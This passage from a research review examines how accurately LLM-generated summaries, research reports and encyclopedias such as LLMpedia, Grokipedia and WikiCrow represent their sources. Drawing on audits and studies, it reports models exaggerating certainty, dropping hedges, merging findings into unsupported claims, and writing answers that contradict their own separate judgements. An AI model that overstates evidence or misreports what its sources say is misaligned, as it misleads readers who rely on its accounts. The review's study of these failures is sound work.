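Belem and colleagues found the opposite of what Peters and Chin-Yee had found about temperature. Setting it to 0 increased changes in certainty by 9% to 20%, mostly towards greater certainty. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so each result may be right in its own setting, but a wiki builder can't rely on a low temperature to fix the problem. Explicitly instructing the models to preserve certainty worked better. It made them about as likely to lower certainty as to raise it, although about 40% of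 the rewritten sentences still differed from the original.

A generated page usually combines several sources, and tests of single sentences cannot cover this. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, October 2026) examined seven systems that write long reports with citations, most of them by searching the web. For each main conclusion in a report, one program searched the cited documents for support, and another for anything that limited or contradicted it. A judging model weighed the two sets of evidence and scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more meant the report had materially overstated the evidence.

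Every system overstated at least 22% of its conclusions on each of four sets of questions. The rate was 25% to 27% for OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6, 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Very few conclusions from these three systems scored 5, so their errors were usually exaggerations rather than inventions. A person who scored a sample of the same conclusions agreed with only 62% of the judge's findings of material overstatement, so the true rates may well be lower, but this probably doesn't explain the large differences between systems.

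Models repeatedly combine separate findings into a claim that none of the sources supports, a fault similar to the over-association that Wikipedia editors noticed in STORM's articles. One report stated that combining three methods for making a language model more efficient would let developers build very large models without a matching rise in response times. Each method had reduced computation in some settings, but none of the sources included a test of all three together or evidence that the savings add up.

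### Comparisons with people

People exaggerate research too. Earlier studies reviewed by Belem and colleagues suggest that the media exaggerate about 30% of scientific findings. A fairer test of models is whether they exaggerate more than the people who would otherwise write the summaries.

Peters and Chin-Yee tested this with their 100 full-length medical articles, each of which had an expert's summary in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication that summarises research for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries.

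Odds are easy to misread because they divide the number of times something happens by the number of times it doesn't, rather than by the total. If 20 out of 100 expert summaries were broad, the odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 1.2, which corresponds to 55 broad summaries out of 100. The models would then write broad summaries 2.75 times as often as the experts, not 4.85 times.

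Press coverage of the study includes an example of human overgeneralisation. According to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were "five times more likely" than human experts to oversimplify findings in an analysis of 4,900 summaries. But the comparison with experts used 600 of the models' summaries, none of them from Llama. The experts were specialists writing for other specialists. Peters and Chin-Yee note that university press offices have stronger reasons to exaggerate, so models might compare better with them.

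As a rough comparison, Belem and colleagues applied their measure to news reports that people had written about the same scientific findings. Certainty changed in 24% of these reports, against 44% to 75% of the models' news versions. This isn't a controlled test, because the journalists may have had different information and aims. But it suggests that the models were doing more than copying the habits of science journalism.

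*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) reviews several broader evaluations in which readers preferred models' summaries to human ones or found them about equal. One, from 2023, concluded that conventional research on summarising was no longer necessary. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues then ran their own blind test with five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Readers ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on five-point scales for informativeness and faithfulness, while those by GPT and Claude scored higher for coherence.

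This may explain the earlier results. When readers only have to say which summary is better, smooth prose can make up for missing content, especially if they haven't studied the original closely. The differences are still modest. If nobody would otherwise have summarised a paper, a model's summary that is half a point less faithful than a person's could be well worth having, provided the reader knows a model wrote it.

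### Abstracts, extracts and full papers

Some of the overconfidence in summaries may come from the papers themselves. As the previous section explained, a program that can't get past a paywall works from the abstract. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) examined whether authors state their results more strongly in the abstract than elsewhere in the paper. He gave about 34,000 full articles from eight journals to GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The model rated how strongly the authors claimed their main result in the abstract, discussion and conclusions, each on a scale from 1 to 10. The results are based on the about 14,000 articles that received all three ratings.

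In six of the journals, on subjects from agronomy and electronics to health care, the discussion section received the lowest average rating. In the humanities and social science journals, the ratings differed little between sections. A program that reads only the abstract of a health care paper would therefore tend to miss the most cautious account of the result.

The study was limited to one model and a small number of journals from a single publisher, MDPI. The model read each paper in full and rated its sections, but wrote no summaries. It is reasonable to infer that it would write more confidently after reading only the abstract, but Thelwall did not test this.

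Systems that search the web may read even less than an abstract. Singha Roy and colleagues recorded which documents two of their systems opened. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the documents it cited and, for the rest, worked from search-result extracts with a median length of 585 characters, roughly 100 words. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. In about two-thirds of their reports, the systems had not opened a single page, although a reader who sees a long list of references would naturally assume they had read the sources.

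The researchers then tried giving the systems the full text of the documents they had cited, and instructing them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. Neither change alone helped Luna much, and the instructions helped Sonnet 5 somewhat more than the documents did. Together, the two changes cut the share of materially overstated conclusions from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. The reports became longer, and often the wording became less absolute while the main message stayed the same.

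This is encouraging for wiki builders, because they can use both remedies whenever they have the full text. It also qualifies the earlier finding that requests for accuracy backfire. "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" gives a model little guidance on what to change. Instructions about the strength of evidence are more specific, and they seem to work best when the model is given the evidence itself.

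### Summaries of summaries

Many wikis pass a finding through several rounds of summarising. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested an extreme case of this in *Lost Before Translation*. They gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate three libraries and asked it to share the important parts with another AI agent. A fresh copy of the model received the result with the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. They ran the whole chain 100 times.

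The researchers tracked 26 details in the story. On average, 8.8 survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The two hedges, including a councilman's remark that the budget was "likely to increase", had a half-life of one step, meaning that half were gone after a single retelling. Quotations and percentages had half-lives of one to three steps. People's names lasted longer, and the city's name survived in every chain. At the end, the researchers asked the model to rewrite the message for a human reader. This restored almost nothing, because the missing details were no longer in the text the model received.

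The order in which the model dropped details matters more than how much it dropped. The final versions had only about 50 words, and the model had been told to pass on the important parts, so it had to leave something out. It first dropped the material that would help a reader judge the story, but kept the names that make a story sound specific. The evidence for this order is fairly thin because it comes from one short article with two hedges and one place name.

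A second text described three views on how organisations should handle personal data. After 100 steps, an average of 0.91 of the three views remained, and 41% of the final texts no longer mentioned that the choice involved trade-offs. In an encyclopedia, that would make a live dispute look settled. On two political questions, arguments for and against a policy survived about equally well, but less persuasive arguments tended to disappear when they competed with stronger ones.

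The chains moved all ten versions of a text on artificial sweeteners towards a moderate level of confidence. The versions ranged from one full of hedges to one that called weight loss "a biological certainty". The most hedged became bolder, and the most extreme became more cautious by a slightly larger amount. This is an improvement when the source exaggerates, but a loss when a small study was hedged for good reason.

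Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested the effect on readers, with about 200 people for each kind of text. Those who read the original library story answered 81% of factual questions correctly, while those who read a version from the end of a chain answered 42% correctly, mostly because that version lacked the information they needed. Almost nobody in the second group could name the councilman who had opposed the plan, presumably because the text no longer included his name. These readers noticed that something was missing and rated the story as less informative.

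The increase in trust came from a separate experiment with two of the sweetener texts, one hedged and one assertive. On a seven-point scale, trust rose from 3.56 to 4.30 for the hedged text after the chain, and from 3.19 to 4.36 for the assertive one. Because the experiments were separate, they don't show that the same people trusted a text more and learned less from it. Readers may also have been right to trust the new version of the assertive text more, since the chain had toned down the original's exaggerations.

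In real wikis, unlike in this experiment, a finding may go through only three or four steps between the paper and the page, the instructions usually ask for a full article, and some systems can return to the source. The figure of 8.8 out of 26 is therefore a poor guide to how much a typical page loses. But if hedges disappear in the first step or two, even a short process would remove them.

Belem and colleagues ran shorter chains with a task closer to careful editing, in which a model paraphrased its own output five times. For scientific findings, most of the change in certainty came with the first paraphrase. For sentences from radiology reports, which contain about three times as many hedges, the changes accumulated over successive paraphrases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of these sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

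Updates can also make a chain longer than it looks. If a model rewrote a page every week from the previous version, the text would go through about 50 steps in a year. Working from the original papers for each revision would avoid this, but the model would have to read them again every time.

### Retractions, spin and weak research

A model can accurately summarise a paper that nobody should rely on. The clearest case is a retracted article, which a journal has withdrawn, often because of serious errors or misconduct. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three downloadable models, without web access, the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models classified 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. When they did identify a retraction, they often gave the wrong reasons for it. There were only 28 false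 alarms among 34,070 unretracted articles.

This weakness of parametric memory is easy to fix, because retractions are public and a program can look them up. The program needs to keep checking after the wiki is published, since a journal may retract a paper months or years after the wiki cites it.

Spin, which means presenting a result as more favourable than the data justify, is harder to detect. A paper might, for instance, emphasise a minor benefit when the main outcome of a trial showed none. No register lists papers with spin, and a test that only compares a summary with the abstract will miss any spin the summary repeats from it. More than half of the 200 abstracts in Peters and Chin-Yee's study already had a broad conclusion. Some were no doubt justified, but a model that reproduced an unjustified one would have counted as accurate.

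To notice spin, a model has to compare a claim with the paper's own results or with other research. Models may not be sceptical enough to do this unprompted. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that they consistently gave general scientific claims higher ratings than laypeople did. It suggests that models may also fail to allow for publication bias, the tendency for studies that find no effect to go unpublished. It also says the models' reading of such claims may sometimes be appropriate, because laypeople can distrust science for poor reasons.

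Models do better when they have a specific claim to check. In November 2026, Zyskind asked six leading systems whether earlier research had already answered 40 questions (*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*). The questions came from newly accepted papers that were too recent for the models to have seen in training, and he kept those papers out of their searches. One question was whether a model could use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they would share. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol replied that others had substantially studied this and cited a paper, but that paper had examined different privacy settings and used far more of each person's history.

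In their answers to the 40 questions, the models described a cited paper as fully or almost fully answering the question 43 times, and 34 of those descriptions were wrong. Yet the models rejected 31 of the 34 when Zyskind asked them to check the cited papers separately. GPT-6 Astra judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied when it had to answer yes or no, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. More capable models judged better but had larger gaps between what they judged and what they wrote, so better models alone may not solve the problem. When Zyskind instead built the answers from the models' separate judgements and checks, the share of Astra's answers that plainly called the question unstudied rose to 95%. A wiki could similarly have a model compare each sentence with the cited paper before publication.

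That method can catch a sentence that overstates a paper, but it doesn't check whether the paper is any good. The evidence that models can judge research quality is weaker. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose between two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Proposals have no results to examine, so models may be better at assessing finished papers. But they need similar judgement to decide which of two conflicting studies deserves more weight on a page, or to score rigor automatically, as on Longterm Wiki.

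## How many claims in generated encyclopedias check out

Most statements in an encyclopedia are simple facts, such as when a school opened, where a river rises or who ran an agency during a war. Unlike the conclusion of a clinical trial, they rarely need a hedge, so researchers can mark them right or wrong and count the results. Yet published accuracy figures for generated articles range from below 60% to above 98%, sometimes for the same set of articles. Much of that spread comes from what the researchers counted and which evidence they used, so this section describes the methods before the results.

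### How an audit works

The audit of LLMpedia, the encyclopedia that three model families wrote from parametric memory, follows the usual pattern. Saeed and Razniewski had a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, extract up to ten atomic claims from each sampled article. Each claim had to name its subject, so that it made sense alone, and contain only one assertion about it.

A program then searched for evidence using only the subject's name. Searching for the article's own sentences might have favoured pages that agreed with them and missed pages that did not. The program looked first at the subject's Wikipedia page. In a separate check, it excluded Wikipedia and took up to three pages from other sites, favouring a list of 133 sites with quality scores. On this list, the Encyclopaedia Britannica scores 100, the journal *Nature* 95 and the health site WebMD 72. The program did not fetch full pages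 from sites that scored below 60.

Finally, GPT-4.1-nano compared each claim with the evidence. Its instructions were never to treat missing information as a contradiction. Suppose an article gives a school's opening year as 1920. If the evidence gives 1850, the claim is refuted. If the evidence shows only that the school is in Paris and teaches art, the claim is unverifiable. Without this rule, the model might treat every fact missing from Wikipedia as an error.

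The verdicts give the true rate, which counts every claim, and precision, which leaves out the unverifiable ones. The two can be far apart. Saeed and Razniewski show ten claims from LLMpedia's page on the Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a conference on language technology. Wikipedia supported four of them, contradicted none and left six open:

- true rate = 4 ÷ (4 + 0 + 6) = 40%
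- precision = 4 ÷ (4 + 0) = 100%

The wider web supported five of the six open claims, which raised the true rate to 90% (nine of ten claims) although the page had not changed. A low true rate can therefore mean either that the page is poor or that there was too little evidence to check it against.

### The results for LLMpedia

The public audit covers 20,092 claims from 2,010 articles, or about one article in 650. Its main figures come from 1,000 articles drawn at random from the million or so that GPT-5-mini wrote. Only 567 of these articles were on subjects with a Wikipedia page. In those 567, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% unverifiable. Precision was 97.1%.

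The results depend heavily on how well known the subject is. LLMpedia began with an article on Vannevar Bush and grew by following links, and its subjects become more obscure the further they are from that article.

| Links from Bush | Subjects with a Wikipedia page | Articles checked | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 92% | 184 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
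| 3 | 84% | 168 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 67% | 134 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 56% | 111 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 51% | 102 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The 94% in the first row comes from only ten articles, but the decline from the second row to the last is large and steady. This decline probably also explains why the same model reached 89.5% when Saeed and Razniewski compared ways of writing the articles. They generated only 5,000 articles per version for that comparison, which would have kept the subjects close to Bush. The true rate depends on the choice of subjects as much as on the model.

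The other 433 subjects in the random sample had no Wikipedia page. The program found usable evidence elsewhere on the web for 311 of them. This evidence supported 57.6% of the claims about those subjects, refuted 0.6%, and neither supported nor refuted 41.8%. These percentages exclude the 122 subjects for which the program found no usable evidence. Counting all claims about those 122 as unverifiable would lower the supported share to about 41%.

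The other two models showed the same pattern. On subjects that all three had chosen to write about, Wikipedia supported 88.6% of GPT-5-mini's claims, 85.8% of DeepSeek's and 79.1% of Llama's. On samples from each model's own choice of subjects, the figures fell to 78.6%, 77.6% and 64.5%. Precision was at least 94% in every case.

### What lies behind the unverifiable claims

Saeed and Razniewski conclude from the table that GPT-5-mini does not make more false statements about obscure subjects, and that less outside evidence is available for checking claims about them. The refuted share stays at or below 2% at every distance, but a judge can refute a claim only if some source gives the correct fact. A wrong opening year for a famous university is easy to catch because dozens of pages give the right one. If no page states when a village school opened, any year the model gives counts as unverifiable.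 The refuted share could therefore stay flat even if the model were inventing more and more. In their paper on the website, Saeed and Razniewski say more cautiously that the evidence is not enough to tell little-known facts from plausible hallucinations.

Based on the verdicts alone, the share of true claims in the random sample could be from 68% to 99%. It would be about 98% if the unverifiable claims were right as often as the others, and about 84% if half of the unverifiable claims were wrong. The 98% figure may be too high, since Ghosh and colleagues found hallucination to be a major problem in GPTKB, which also covers many obscure subjects.

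Saeed and Razniewski also compare the 68.4% with the scores of over 90% that leading models achieve on MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice exam, and describe a gap of more than 21 percentage points. They rightly point out that exams cover only what somebody thought to ask, and so miss most obscure subjects. But the size of the gap means little, because the two figures are not like for like. Every MMLU question has a known answer, so none of the answers are unverifiable, and a model that guesses among the options will sometimes be right. Using LLMpedia's precision of 97.1%, which leaves out unverifiable claims, would make the model appear to do better in its articles than in the exam, but that comparison would not be like for like either.

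The sampling within articles is also weak. Ten claims cover only part of a GPT-5-mini article, which averages nearly 900 words. The extracting model selected those claims and may have favoured prominent facts that the writing model was likely to get right.

The judge also sometimes finds contradictions where there are none, which makes the articles look slightly worse than they are. Saeed and Razniewski asked a person to review 99 of its verdicts based on Wikipedia. The person agreed with 29 of 33 "supported" verdicts, 31 of 33 "unverifiable" ones and 27 of 33 "refuted" ones. In a smaller review of verdicts based on the wider web, the person agreed with only seven of ten "refuted" verdicts.

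Saeed and Razniewski argue that the judge's mistakes largely cancel out. That holds for a sample with equal numbers of each verdict, but the actual audit had more than 50 supported verdicts for every refuted one. If one in 33 supported verdicts should have been a refutation, the share of false claims would rise from 1.2% to about 3%. The review covered only 33 supported verdicts, too few to rule this out. The rate of contradiction is probably low, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 1.2%.

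Claims about research are even harder to judge. *DeepFact* (2026) tested checkers on claims from long research reports. Its own checker investigates each claim in several steps. It was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE, an established method that also splits a text into claims and searches for evidence on each. An audit that works well for birthplaces may be unreliable on a page about a disputed treatment.

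The extracting model skips hedged statements, so dropping a hedge can improve a page's result in the audit. For example, the audit ignores a statement that a drug may help some patients, but may well count it as a supported claim if the page says instead that the drug helps patients. The judge had a label for claims that were partly right but overstated, but could use it only when the evidence contradicted the claim.

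### LLMpedia and Grokipedia compared

Saeed and Razniewski used the same method to compare articles by GPT-5-mini with Grokipedia's. They took 1,000 of the most heavily edited subjects on English Wikipedia that Grokipedia also covered. GPT-5-mini wrote an article on each from memory, and the researchers downloaded Grokipedia's versions on 24 February 2026.

| | LLMpedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
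| **Checked against Wikipedia** | | |
| Supported | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| Refuted | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Unverifiable | 13.3% | 19.1% |
| **Checked against other websites** | | |
| Supported | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| Refuted | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Unverifiable | 23.0% | 24.9% |

Surprisingly, a small model working from memory did better than a system that seems to look things up. Saeed and Razniewski suspect that Grokipedia retrieves text without checking that it is about the right person. They found one article that confused a politician with a basketball player and another that blended three people into one. Both articles make the same kind of error as the merging of Bill Adair with a baseball coach.

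The lead of 6.9 percentage points comes partly from using Wikipedia as the evidence, because any correct detail that Grokipedia adds to Wikipedia's account then counts as unverifiable. Adair credits Grokipedia with finding such details. When other websites are the evidence, the lead shrinks to 2.9 points. Scores also vary by around 30 points from article to article, so Grokipedia's page could easily be the better one on a given subject. The comparison uses famous subjects, on which GPT-5-mini's memory is at its best, so it gives no reason to expect the same result for a minor politician or a small town.

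The difference in refuted claims is more informative because it hardly changes with the evidence used. Grokipedia's rate is below 2% but more than twice LLMpedia's in both checks. This low rate can be consistent with the 32 errors that Adair counted in a single article about himself, because he read the whole article rather than ten claims and knew facts about his own life that may not be on any website. An audit would have classed many of those errors as unverifiable rather than refuted.

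### WikiCrow and Wikipedia

In one well-documented case, experts who did not know which text was which rated generated articles about human genes above Wikipedia's. Researchers often need a quick account of an unfamiliar gene, but when FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, built a system to write them at the end of 2023, Wikipedia had a full article on only 3,639 of the 19,255 genes that carry instructions for making proteins. FutureHouse's *WikiCrow* describes how the system drafted articles on the other 15,616. FutureHouse estimated that about 9% of the statements were incorrect, according to the announcement quoted in Human Progress' *Automating Synthesis of Human Scientific Knowledge*.

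The better-known test came in September 2024, with a new version built on a program called PaperQA2. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge*, explain how PaperQA2 answers a question:

1. It turns the question into keywords, searches for papers and splits them into passages.
2. It ranks the passages, and a language model summarises the best ones with the question in mind and scores each for relevance.
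3. It can follow citations from the most relevant papers to older and newer ones.
4. It writes an answer from the highest-scoring summaries and cites a source for each part, or replies that it cannot answer.

The program can search again if it has found too little. WikiCrow uses it to write separate sections on a gene's structure, function, interactions and medical importance, and GPT-4 Turbo adds an overview.

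The option not to answer affects accuracy a good deal. The researchers wrote 248 multiple-choice questions whose answers appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. When PaperQA2 gave an answer, it was right 85.2% of the time, compared with 73.8% for people who had or were studying for a doctorate. Across all the questions, including the 22% it declined, it got 66.0% right and the people got 67.7%. PaperQA2 made fewer wrong guesses than the people did, but it did not find more answers.

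To compare WikiCrow with Wikipedia, the researchers had it write articles on 240 genes that already had full Wikipedia pages. Four outside experts graded 375 statements from the two sources. The researchers had shuffled the statements and put all the references into one format to hide which source each statement came from.

| Experts' verdict | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Has a citation that supports it | 83.0% | 61.5% |
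| Has a citation that does not support it | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| Has no citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |

Among statements with a citation, 86.1% of WikiCrow's had support and 71.2% of Wikipedia's did. The experts judged whether a statement was correct according to the source it cited, not whether it was true. They had to fail even a true statement if it cited a database that readers would need to search themselves. Wikipedia's uncited statements may also all be accurate. The table is therefore better evidence of whether readers can verify the articles than of whether the articles are true.

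Skarlinski and colleagues came closer to measuring truth when they reviewed the unsupported statements one by one. Twelve of WikiCrow's and 26 of Wikipedia's contradicted their sources, went beyond them or had no basis in them. Most of the others, ten from WikiCrow and 16 from Wikipedia, were probably right but cited the wrong source. WikiCrow's advantage in the first group was statistically significant, but the difference in the second could easily be due to chance.

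Bayer (2024) reviewed the study for a newsletter about Wikipedia in *Article-writing AI is less "prone to reasoning errors (or hallucinations)"*. He noted that the experts could accept a statement its source did not support if a biology undergraduate would know it, which is more lenient than Wikipedia's rules. The leniency applied to both sides, though, and he still considered the result remarkable. The grading was also somewhat uncertain, because the experts disagreed on nine of the 40 statements that more than one of them graded.

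The choice of topic limits the result more than the grading does. Gene articles follow a fixed plan, their facts are in journal papers, and few volunteers maintain them. Wikipedia's task force on genes was inactive when Bayer wrote. A busy page on a war or a president has many more editors, and its sources are harder to reconcile. Skarlinski and colleagues warned that a model such as GPT-4 would probably hallucinate often if asked to write the articles without their retrieval system.

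Another of their experiments shows that a cited paper can support a false claim. They used PaperQA2 to compare claims from 93 biology papers with the rest of the literature, and it reported an average of 2.3 contradictions per paper. Experts agreed with 70% of those they examined. For example, a 2010 paper linked high levels of a protein called LEF1 to longer survival in bowel cancer, while a 2011 study linked them to shorter survival. An article about the gene could cite either paper accurately and still give readers the wrong idea.

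The unsupported rate was 13.5% in 2024, compared with an estimate of 9% for the first version. The researchers attribute the lower earlier figures to an easier method, which used only single sentences with one source and tended to draw on longer, better articles. The difference between the two rates therefore doesn't show that the articles got worse.

### Expert checks of research reports

FutureHouse moved its platform to a commercial spinout, Edison Scientific, in November 2025, and the new company launched Kosmos the same day (Rodriques and Hinks, 2025, *Announcing Kosmos*). Kosmos searches the literature and analyses data for up to 12 hours, reads about 1,500 papers in a typical run and writes reports with a citation for every statement. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, asked scientists to test 102 statements from three reports by repeating the analysis or searching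 the literature, without seeing the sources Kosmos had cited.

Overall, 79.4% of the statements were accurate. The figure was 82.1% (23 of 28) for statements drawn from the literature and 57.9% (11 of 19) for those that interpreted the literature and the data together. Both of these figures are rough because the samples are small, but the gap is plausible because it matches the earlier finding that models combine separate results into claims that none of the sources supports. It also suggests that a single accuracy figure for a generated page can hide large differences between its parts. The background section may be sound while almost half the claims in the paragraph that draws it together are wrong.

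Kosmos's reports concern new discoveries, which are harder to get right than encyclopedia facts, and the study had no human-written reports for comparison. Kosmos's developers also ran the test and chose the three reports. Even so, the specialists, who did their own checking, arrived at a figure of about 80%, well below the precision of 97% or more that an automatic judge gave LLMpedia. The gap is partly because the specialists had no "unverifiable" option and had to decide every case.

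In another kind of expert comparison, people judge which of two reports is better. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected 360 reports from nine current systems, including ChatGPT Deep Research running on GPT-6, and had people compare 80 pairs without knowing which system wrote each report. Its automatic evaluator agreed with their preferences on 69 of the 80 pairs. The evaluator gave the GPT-6 system 93 out of 100 for responsiveness, which means doing what the task asked. None of these results measures the share of a report's claims that are true. A report can cover every point in the question, win the comparison and still contain false statements, especially if the other report contains more of them.

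### From single claims to whole pages

The most recent large audit of claims covers business writing rather than encyclopedias, but it tests newer models that worked from documents. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave four models the official filings of 30 companies for each of 12 quarters. The models wrote 1,440 memos of 900 to 1,200 words, most about as long as an LLMpedia article or slightly longer. A program split the memos into 77,272 claims and checked each against the filings the model had received.

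| Model | Claims refuted | Memos with at least one refuted claim | Refuted claims in each such memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.77% | 36.9% | 3.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28% | 40.6% | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.17% | 40.3% | 1.41 |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 1.19% | 41.1% | 1.54 |

Fewer than two claims in a hundred contradicted the filings, yet about four memos in ten contained at least one such claim. The arithmetic is simple. If each claim has a probability p of being wrong, and a page has n claims, the chance that the page contains at least one error is:

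1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1.2% and 50 claims, the formula gives a 45% chance of at least one error. It assumes that errors are independent, but they tend to cluster. This is clearest for GPT-5.5. Given its error rate and the length of its memos, the formula predicts errors in about 68% of them, but only 37% had any. One oversight often produced several refuted claims. A memo on Home Depot, for example, said in three sections that the company had not disclosed its growth in comparable sales, although the earnings release reported a rise of 0.8%. False statements that a figure was missing made up 132 of GPT-5.5's 402 refuted claims.

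The memos contained an average of about 54 claims each. If LLMpedia's articles are similarly dense, its auditors checked roughly a fifth of the claims in each. A refuted rate of 1.2% would then mean that about four in ten articles contain a statement that the evidence contradicts. An error rate of 1% is a small risk for a reader who looks up one fact, but a reader who relies on the whole page is much more likely to encounter an error, and nothing in the text shows which sentence is wrong.

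Luo and colleagues' figures for supported claims are less clear. Their program fully verified between 37% and 47% of each model's claims and partly verified another 27% to 42%. Most of the rest were unverifiable or were not the kind of statement that could be checked against the filings. Human reviewers agreed with the program on 188 of 200 claims it had refuted. But the published review of the "verified" labels still has placeholders where its results should be, so readers can't tell how many incorrect claims the program marked as verified.

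An investment professional who read some of the memos closely found mistakes that would be easy to miss. One model had swapped two adjacent rows of a table of forecasts. Others had treated operating cash flow and free cash flow as the same thing, or described events from after the period as established facts. The program tended to mark claims about these later events as unverified rather than refuted, because nothing in the filings contradicted them. As with LLMpedia's obscure subjects, the count of refuted claims leaves out errors that the evidence doesn't cover.

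These models were given the right documents and mostly had to report what was in them. Accuracy can be far lower when models have to judge how a source bears on a question. Zyskind also gave six current systems the relevant papers, instead of letting them search, and had them judge whether this earlier research had already answered a question. The systems described a paper as a full or almost full answer 38 times, and independent checks rejected 26 of those descriptions. When the systems checked their own descriptions, they caught 21 of the 26 errors but also rejected three of the 12 correct ones.

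## Which sources generated articles cite

Readers can use footnotes to check a generated article, but only if the footnotes lead to useful sources. Several research teams have compared Grokipedia's footnotes with Wikipedia's, mostly by counting them and sorting them by type of source, which a computer can do for hundreds of thousands of articles. None of the large comparisons tried to check whether the sources support the sentences that cite them, a much slower task.

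### Grokipedia's first release

In the largest comparison, *What did Elon change?*, two researchers at Cornell Tech downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles between 28 and 30 October 2025, nearly all of the site's first release, version 0.1. They compared each article with the Wikipedia article of the same title. Grokipedia had almost twice as many citations in total, probably because its articles were longer.

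The researchers assessed the quality of the sources using a list of 880 websites whose reliability Wikipedia's editors have often discussed. The editors put each site in a category such as "generally reliable", "generally unreliable" or "blacklisted".

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to generally reliable sites | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to generally unreliable sites | 2.9% | 5.4% |
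| Citations to blacklisted sites | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted site | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Most citations in both encyclopedias are to websites the list does not cover. Among the websites it covers, Wikipedia cites more than four generally reliable sources for every generally unreliable one, while Grokipedia cites about 1.4.

The contrast was sharper in articles without a notice crediting Wikipedia for reused text. Of these, 11.7% cited a blacklisted site, compared with 0.9% of Wikipedia's articles on the same subjects. They were also 3.2 times as likely as Wikipedia's articles to cite a generally unreliable site. However, a missing notice does not prove that an article's text is original. The entry on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India has no notice but repeats a passage from Wikipedia word for word, including the error "Commissioned on 1996".

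The 3.2 figure makes the difference in quality look larger than it is, because an article with more citations has more chances to include a bad one. Suppose 3% of all citations go to unreliable sites. An article with 10 citations then has a 26% chance of including at least one, and an equally careful article with 30 citations has a 60% chance. Comparing the share of citations that go to unreliable sites avoids this problem, and across the whole site that share was nearly twice Wikipedia's.

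Grokipedia was also more likely to rewrite articles that were already well sourced on Wikipedia. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) also examined the launch version and counted an article as rewritten if it lacked the notice. The number of references in the Wikipedia article was the strongest predictor of rewriting, ahead of page views and recent editing. In the Cornell data, the articles that Wikipedia rates most highly were much more likely to lack the notice than its short, basic ones. The comparison of rewritten articles is therefore between Grokipedia and some of Wikipedia's best work. It is a poor guide to subjects that Wikipedia covers thinly, where a generated article could well have better sources.

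### Fewer references for each claim

Grokipedia has more citations in total than Wikipedia but fewer per word, so the higher total doesn't mean that its text is better supported. *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 17,790 pairs of articles, drawn from the 20,000 most-edited pages on English Wikipedia and downloaded in November 2025. Grokipedia averaged 20 references per 1,000 words and Wikipedia averaged 35.

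The researchers combined eight measures of similarity in wording, meaning and style into a single score, and the pairs of articles fell into two groups. Grokipedia's article closely resembled Wikipedia's in 34% of the pairs and differed substantially in the other 66%. The Grokipedia articles that closely resembled Wikipedia's averaged 21 references per 1,000 words, compared with 34 in the matching Wikipedia articles.

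A likely reason is that Grokipedia copied some text without its footnotes. *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia* (Tuquero, 2025) gives an example from PolitiFact's review, in which a plagiarism checker found a 96% match between Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's articles about the weekday Monday. Wikipedia's article had 22 references, while Grokipedia's had only the notice crediting Wikipedia, so a reader looking for a source would have had to go to Wikipedia.

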